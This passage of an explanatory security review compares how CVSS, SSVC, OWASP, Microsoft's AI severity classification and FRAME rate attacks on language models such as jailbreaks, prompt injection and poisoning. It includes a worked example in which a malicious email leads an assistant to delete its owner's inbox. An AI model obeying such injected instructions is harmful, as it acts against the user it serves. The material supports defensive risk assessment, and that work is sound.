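Under every scheme, Mansour Bahar and Wazan reviewed and averaged ratings from GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity AI. To see whether a factor separates attacks, they measured how much it varied among the eight attacks of one type. They used the coefficient of variation for numbers and entropy for categories:

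```
Coefficient of variation = standard deviation / mean
Entropy = −Σ p × log2(p)
```

Here p is the share of attacks with a given value. Entropy is 0 if all eight attacks have the same value and 1 if they split evenly between two values. With three possible values it can reach 1.58.

The first table gives the lowest and highest variation that they reported across the seven types.

| Scheme and group | Variation within a type |
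|---|---|
| DREAD | Damage 5–13%, reproducibility 7–21%, exploitability 9–14%, affected users 7–12%, discoverability 6–13% |
| OWASP, attacker | Skill 7–14%, motivation 4–8%, opportunity 0–13%, number of attackers 7–15% |
| OWASP, vulnerability | Ease of discovery 5–15%, ease of exploit 6–9%, defenders' awareness 7–12%, intrusion detection 7–15% |
| OWASP, technical impact | Confidentiality 6–50%, integrity 6–56%, availability 0–83% |
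| OWASP, business impact | Finances 0–12%, reputation 6–10%, non-compliance 5–22%, privacy 7–21% |

The 21% for the reproducibility of prompt injection looks like an arithmetic error. The eight ratings are 9, 8, 9, 8, 9, 8, 6 and 6, which give 15%. The highest figure for reproducibility is then 18%, for white-box jailbreaks.

The second table shows the results of applying the entropy formula to the paper's CVSS v3.1 and SSVC vectors. The last column gives the results for all 56 attacks as one group, which Mansour Bahar and Wazan did not calculate.

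| Factor | Entropy within a type | Entropy across all 56 |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS Attack Vector | 0–0.54 | 0.13 |
| CVSS Attack Complexity | 0.54–0.95 | 1.00 |
| CVSS Privileges Required | 0–1.00 | 0.54 |
| CVSS User Interaction | 0–1.00 | 0.49 |
| CVSS Scope | 0–0.95 | 0.97 |
| CVSS Confidentiality | 0–0.54 | 1.41 |
| CVSS Integrity | 0–1.56 | 1.12 |
| CVSS Availability | 0 | 0 |
| SSVC Exploitation | 0–0.81 | 0.43 |
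| SSVC Automatable | 0–1.00 | 0.64 |
| SSVC Value Density | 0–0.81 | 0.54 |
| SSVC Technical Impact | 0–0.81 | 0.86 |
| SSVC Public Safety Impact | 0–0.81 | 0.64 |

Mansour Bahar and Wazan concluded that all four schemes are inadequate for attacks on language models because most factors hardly vary. Attack Complexity was the only CVSS factor they exempted from this criticism, and they wanted it to have more levels.

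The final ratings bunch together too. Under CVSS, two attacks are Critical, 32 High and 22 Medium. SSVC separates them even less, with 47 in its most urgent category, eight in the second lowest and one in the lowest.

### Is low variation a fault in the metric?

Mansour Bahar and Wazan grouped the attacks by purpose, so some factors could hardly vary within a group. Extraction and inference attacks both aim to reveal information, so a sensible scorer would give them a High confidentiality impact and no integrity impact, and all 16 have those scores. Across all 56 attacks, Confidentiality has an entropy of 1.41 out of a possible 1.58, so it separates the attack types well even though it gives little information within a single type.

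Attack Vector is Network for 55 of the 56 attacks, so it does little to rank them against each other. But most security teams keep one list of vulnerabilities for all their software, and there the metric still separates a jailbreak from a flaw that requires physical access.

The raters are a bigger problem. For the eight white-box jailbreaks, Llama 3.2 gave the same CVSS vector seven times, and Perplexity AI changed only Attack Complexity. The attacks may be that similar, but the systems may also have repeated earlier answers, which Mansour Bahar and Wazan noticed in places. When GPT-4o gave two attacks identical OWASP ratings, they asked it for distinct ones and it changed three values by one point each, so some of the variation they measured came from their own request.

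The three systems also disagreed far more than is apparent from the averages. They all gave the same CVSS severity rating to only three of the 16 jailbreaks, and their scores for one attack ranged from 5.9 to 9.3. For confidentiality in the eight white-box jailbreaks, GPT-4o always entered High and the other two always entered None, so the average is Low, which none of them entered.

Because averaging works on one metric at a time, it can produce a score outside the range of the originals. One white-box jailbreak, Soft Prompt Threats, got 7.9, 7.4 and 7.5 from the three raters, but the averaged vector scores 8.5. GPT-4o rated the attack as requiring local access and High privileges, with a High loss of confidentiality. The other two raters chose network access, no privileges and no loss of confidentiality. The averaged vector has network access, Low privileges and a Low loss of confidentiality,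 a combination no rater chose.

The coefficient of variation divides by the mean, so on a ten-point scale, a one-point difference near the bottom raises it far more than the same difference between 7 and 8. The 83% for availability comes from evasion attacks, where two of the ratings are 0 and six are 1. The OWASP scheme's apparent advantage in variability is therefore partly an artefact of the measure.

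A more serious problem is that scores can vary widely without being accurate. A scheme that assigned its values at random would have nearly the highest possible entropy, but it would be useless. The study had no independent measure of danger, such as the damage in real incidents, so it could not show that CVSS fails to separate dangerous attacks from harmless ones.

A team that ranks only attacks on language models will get little help from the CVSS metrics Attack Vector and Availability. Mansour Bahar and Wazan suggested adding success rates, including the cumulative success rate of repeated attempts, which would fill a gap in CVSS.

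Later work has mostly proposed new factors instead of repeating the test. OWASP's AIVSS adds an agent's capabilities, and the FRAME method adds success rates. *SkillVetBench* reported low average CVSS scores for agent skills that it judged suspicious, but the scores may be low because of the values its scorers entered.

### How far trained people agree

Disagreement between three AI systems would matter less if human scorers agreed with each other. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) tested whether they do, using 196 people who work with CVSS v3.1. The participants averaged 6.5 years of CVSS experience, and half called themselves advanced or expert. Each scored four ordinary software flaws from written descriptions.

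Two of the flaws depend on whether the Attack Vector is Network or Local when a victim's program opens malicious content from the internet. The same question arises for prompt injection.

| Flaw | Network | Local | Value in FIRST's examples | Finn's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Chrome, malicious web content | About 70% | About 30% | Network | 0.33 |
| Adobe Acrobat, malicious PDF | About 40% | About 60% | Local | 0.21 |

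Finn's coefficient is 1 if everyone agrees and close to 0 if the answers vary as much as random ones. Wunder and colleagues class both results as poor agreement. Two randomly chosen participants would give the same answer about 58% of the time for Chrome and 52% for Acrobat. For a flaw that gives an attacker full control once a user opens a file, the v3.1 score is either 8.8 or 7.8, depending on the choice.

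Participants also disagreed on User Interaction and Scope for common flaws such as cross-site scripting. Microsoft and NVD either disagreed on these same metrics or arguably got them wrong for EchoLeak.

Participants were also inconsistent over time. When 59 of them scored the same flaws again nine months later, 68% changed a severity rating. If that figure counts everyone who changed at least one of four ratings, only about a quarter of individual ratings may have changed.

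Earlier studies compared people's scores with NVD's. According to Wunder and colleagues, Holm and Afridi (2015) surveyed 384 people on CVSS v2 and found that 38% of their evaluations differed from NVD's in severity. Allodi and colleagues (2020) had 73 people score 30 flaws under v3.0. Computer science students were less accurate than security students and professionals, but those two groups' scores also varied widely. Allodi and colleagues left out Scope because even the designers of CVSS had trouble identifying its correct value.

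The evidence is mixed on whether training would make CVSS scoring more accurate. Allodi and colleagues found that accuracy rose with experience, but Wunder and colleagues found that errors depended more on the metrics than on the scorers' characteristics, including how well they knew the documentation. About 30% of Wunder's participants had never read the documentation. 85% considered CVSS inconsistent, but 80% still found it useful.

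These figures may understate or overstate how well scorers would agree on flaws in models. Wunder and colleagues picked metrics that experts had already called troublesome, so agreement on a typical metric is probably better. But they also avoided the metrics that depend most on context. Participants complained 67 times that they lacked the context to rate the impact metrics, compared with eight times for Attack Vector. Scorers of model flaws have the most to argue about when rating impact, such as whether a wrong answer is a loss of integrity.

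The study also included two weaknesses that do no damage by themselves, including a server that reveals its version number. CVSS should rate such weaknesses None, but experts consulted by Wunder and colleagues said that scorers give them a very wide range of severities. A jailbreak that produces only rude text poses a similar problem.

There appears to be no comparable study of trained people scoring flaws in AI systems. The closest evidence is the three-rater appendix described above and the small pilots of the medical device rubric, but neither can replace such a study.

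### SSVC's decision tree

Jonathan Spring, who led the 2020 study of identifiers for models, also led the Carnegie Mellon team that wrote SSVC. He had earlier criticised the CVSS formula for having no empirical or theoretical justification. SSVC avoids this problem by using a decision tree instead of a formula. An analyst answers a few questions, and the answers lead to one of four actions: Defer, Scheduled, Out-of-Cycle or Immediate. Scheduled means that the fix can wait for the next regular update, while Out-of-Cycle means that it must be applied sooner.

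The tree depends on who is deciding. Suppliers, who have to develop a fix, answer these questions:

| Factor | What the supplier decides | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | Whether an exploit exists, and whether attackers are using it | None, Proof-of-Concept, Active |
| Automatable | Whether an attacker can automate the attack | No, Yes |
| Value Density | How much one successful attack yields | Diffuse, Concentrated |
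| Technical Impact | How much control or information the attacker gains | Partial, Total |
| Public Safety Impact | How badly the attack could hurt the public | Minimal, Significant |

Automatable and Value Density together set a three-level factor called Utility. Customers, whom SSVC calls deployers, use a separate decision tree that considers exploitation, automation, how exposed their own system is, and what the attack would do to people.

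Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) suits model flaws in some ways. It includes exploitation and safety in the main decision, whereas CVSS leaves customers to add them afterwards. It also recommends an action, so readers are less likely to mistake the result for a measurement.

The tree assumes there is a fix to schedule, though, and it has no factor for how often an attack works. If retraining reduces an attack's success rate from 90% to 5%, the supplier knows from the Immediate rating when to start work, but not whether 5% is low enough to stop.

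It is also unclear whether analysts agree more under SSVC. In Mansour Bahar and Wazan's appendix, the three AI systems chose the same SSVC action for eight of the 16 jailbreaks and the same CVSS severity rating for three. However, almost all the SSVC actions were Immediate, which makes agreement more likely, and for two jailbreaks the three systems chose three different actions. When Mansour Bahar and Wazan checked their method against nine older vulnerabilities, it exactly matched seven existing CVSS vectors but only one SSVC vector.

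### Microsoft's classification for AI systems

Microsoft rates reports about its own AI products in words, as Critical, Important, Moderate or Low. Its *Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* first sorts flaws into three groups by what the attacker does. In the first group, the attacker manipulates individual answers, as in prompt injection and adversarial examples. In the second, the attacker changes the model itself through poisoning. The third covers attacks that extract information, such as training data or the model's weights.

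Within each group, severity depends on the security consequence. For prompt injection, it depends mainly on what the attacker can do to somebody else. If the attacker can steal another user's data or act with that user's privileges, the flaw is Critical when it requires no user interaction and Important when it requires some. An effect that only the attacker sees gets the lowest rating or none.

This scheme is a lookup list, so it needs no arithmetic and has no hidden weights. A researcher can read it before reporting a flaw and make a fair guess at the outcome. Because it lists attacks by name, raters also don't have to argue over whether a misled model has lost integrity.

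One company wrote the scheme for its own products, so another supplier's "Important" may not mean the same thing. The four classes also don't record why a flaw received its rating. Raters must still decide what counts as user interaction, which is one of the questions that CVSS users answered inconsistently.

### One prompt injection under each scheme

The email assistant that deletes an inbox when its owner asks for a summary is a good test case. Suppose a researcher has published a working malicious email, but nobody has yet used it in a real attack.

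In the supplier's SSVC tree, Exploitation is Proof-of-Concept. Automatable is Yes because a script can send the email to thousands of people. Value Density is Diffuse because each success reaches one inbox. Technical Impact is Partial because the attacker deletes mail but doesn't take over the assistant. Public Safety Impact is Minimal, and with these values the tree gives a decision of Scheduled.

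A supplier could object that an attack which works one time in twenty isn't reliably automatable. Here it makes no difference, because the tree gives Scheduled with either answer. Other facts do matter:

- If attackers start to use the email, Exploitation becomes Active and the result is Out-of-Cycle.
- If the assistant manages a hospital's shared mailbox, Value Density could be Concentrated and Public Safety Impact Significant. The result is then Immediate.

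Mansour Bahar and Wazan also got Immediate for indirect prompt injection, using the values Concentrated, Total and Significant. They were rating a technique that attackers could use against many products, so they had to imagine the product. This probably explains much of the crowding in their top category. A supplier rating one flaw in one known product is more likely to get a useful answer from the tree.

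Under Microsoft's classification, deleting someone's mail is a privileged action on another user's behalf, so the flaw is Important or Critical. Which rating applies depends on whether asking for a summary counts as user interaction. FIRST's definitions suggest that it does, but Microsoft entered None for User Interaction when it scored EchoLeak, a similar attack.

| Scheme | Result for the deleted inbox | What it tells the reader |
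|---|---|---|
| CVSS v3.1 | 6.5 (Medium) | Severity in a reasonable worst case |
| CVSS v4.0 | 7.1 (High) | The same, on a recalibrated scale |
| SSVC, supplier | Scheduled | Fix it in the next regular update |
| Microsoft | Important or Critical | How serious Microsoft would consider it in its own products |

The results do not contradict each other, because they do not all measure severity. A Critical flaw that no attacker has used can reasonably wait for a scheduled update, provided the supplier watches for the first real attack. It would make little sense for a bounty programme to pay by SSVC action, because the same researcher would earn more once criminals had copied the email.

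### FRAME and the risk to a whole system

CVSS, SSVC and Microsoft's classification all start from a known flaw. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) starts from a system and produces a ranked list of the attacks its owner should worry about.

The owner first fills in a questionnaire about the system, which requires knowledge of the technology but not of the research on attacks. One part covers the model's task, data and architecture. Another covers how easily a particular attacker could carry out each step, such as feeding altered inputs to the model. The last part covers how much harm would follow from wrong answers, exposed training data or wasted computation. FRAME scales the answers about attack conditions and harm to numbers between 0 and 1. A language model rewords the questions to fit the system, so the owner of a spam filter reads about emails rather than "inputs".

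The remaining steps are automatic:

1. FRAME takes a fixed list of attacks and looks up what each one requires and what it damages.
2. It searches a dataset of published experiments for similar attacks on similar systems, and estimates a success rate from them.
3. It combines feasibility, impact and success rate into a risk score for each attack, and ranks the attacks.

The questionnaire-based scheme accounts for the attack's success rate and the type of attacker, both of which a CVSS Base score leaves out. The owner completes the questionnaire for one kind of attacker at a time, so the same system will get different results for an employee who can edit the training data and a stranger who can only send queries. Scorers using CVSS assume that the attacker already knows the target. This is sensible for a public score but may overstate the risk to a company whose likely attackers know very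 little.

Shapira and colleagues tested FRAME on six applications, including an email security system and a tool that scores customer feedback for online shops. They report "exceptional accuracy" and strong agreement with experts on attacks against machine learning. System owners also took part in the validation.

Those results deserve some caution. The team evaluated its own method, and experts had helped build the table that links attacks to their requirements, which may partly explain the method's agreement with experts. Six systems are also few for a method meant to cover every kind of machine learning. A more demanding test would have several owners complete the questionnaire separately for the same system, since the whole ranking depends on their answers. Wunder and colleagues' results give reason to expect some disagreement.

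The success rates are also uncertain, because researchers measure them on particular models under laboratory conditions, and a supplier's next update can change them. FRAME's estimate for an attack is a starting point that the owner should replace with a result from testing the actual system. FRAME also can't rank an attack that nobody has added to its fixed list.

### Which scheme for which decision

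CVSS is still the practical choice for telling the public about a flaw, because customers and scanners already use it. Scorers often disagree, but the vector string shows where they differ. For the other decisions, a team can do better by starting with a scheme whose output matches the decision. The team can still publish a CVSS score and use AIVSS's ten factors to review an agent's permissions.

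| Decision | Scheme that fits best | Why | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public disclosure | CVSS v4.0, with the full vector string | Customers can check each value and adjust it for their own installation | Scorers disagree on contested metrics, so state the assumptions and the success rate |
| Patch order | SSVC, with the supplier's or deployer's tree | The result is an action, and it changes when attackers start to use the flaw | Rate the flaw in a known product, or almost everything becomes Immediate |
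| Bug bounty payment | Microsoft's classification, or a similar published list of outcomes | Researchers can predict the rating, and it doesn't depend on later attacks | Define user interaction in advance, and don't compare ratings between companies |
| Release of a product | FRAME, or another assessment of the whole system | It covers attacks that nobody has yet reported against the product | It sets no pass mark, and the ranking depends on the owner's answers and the chosen attacker |
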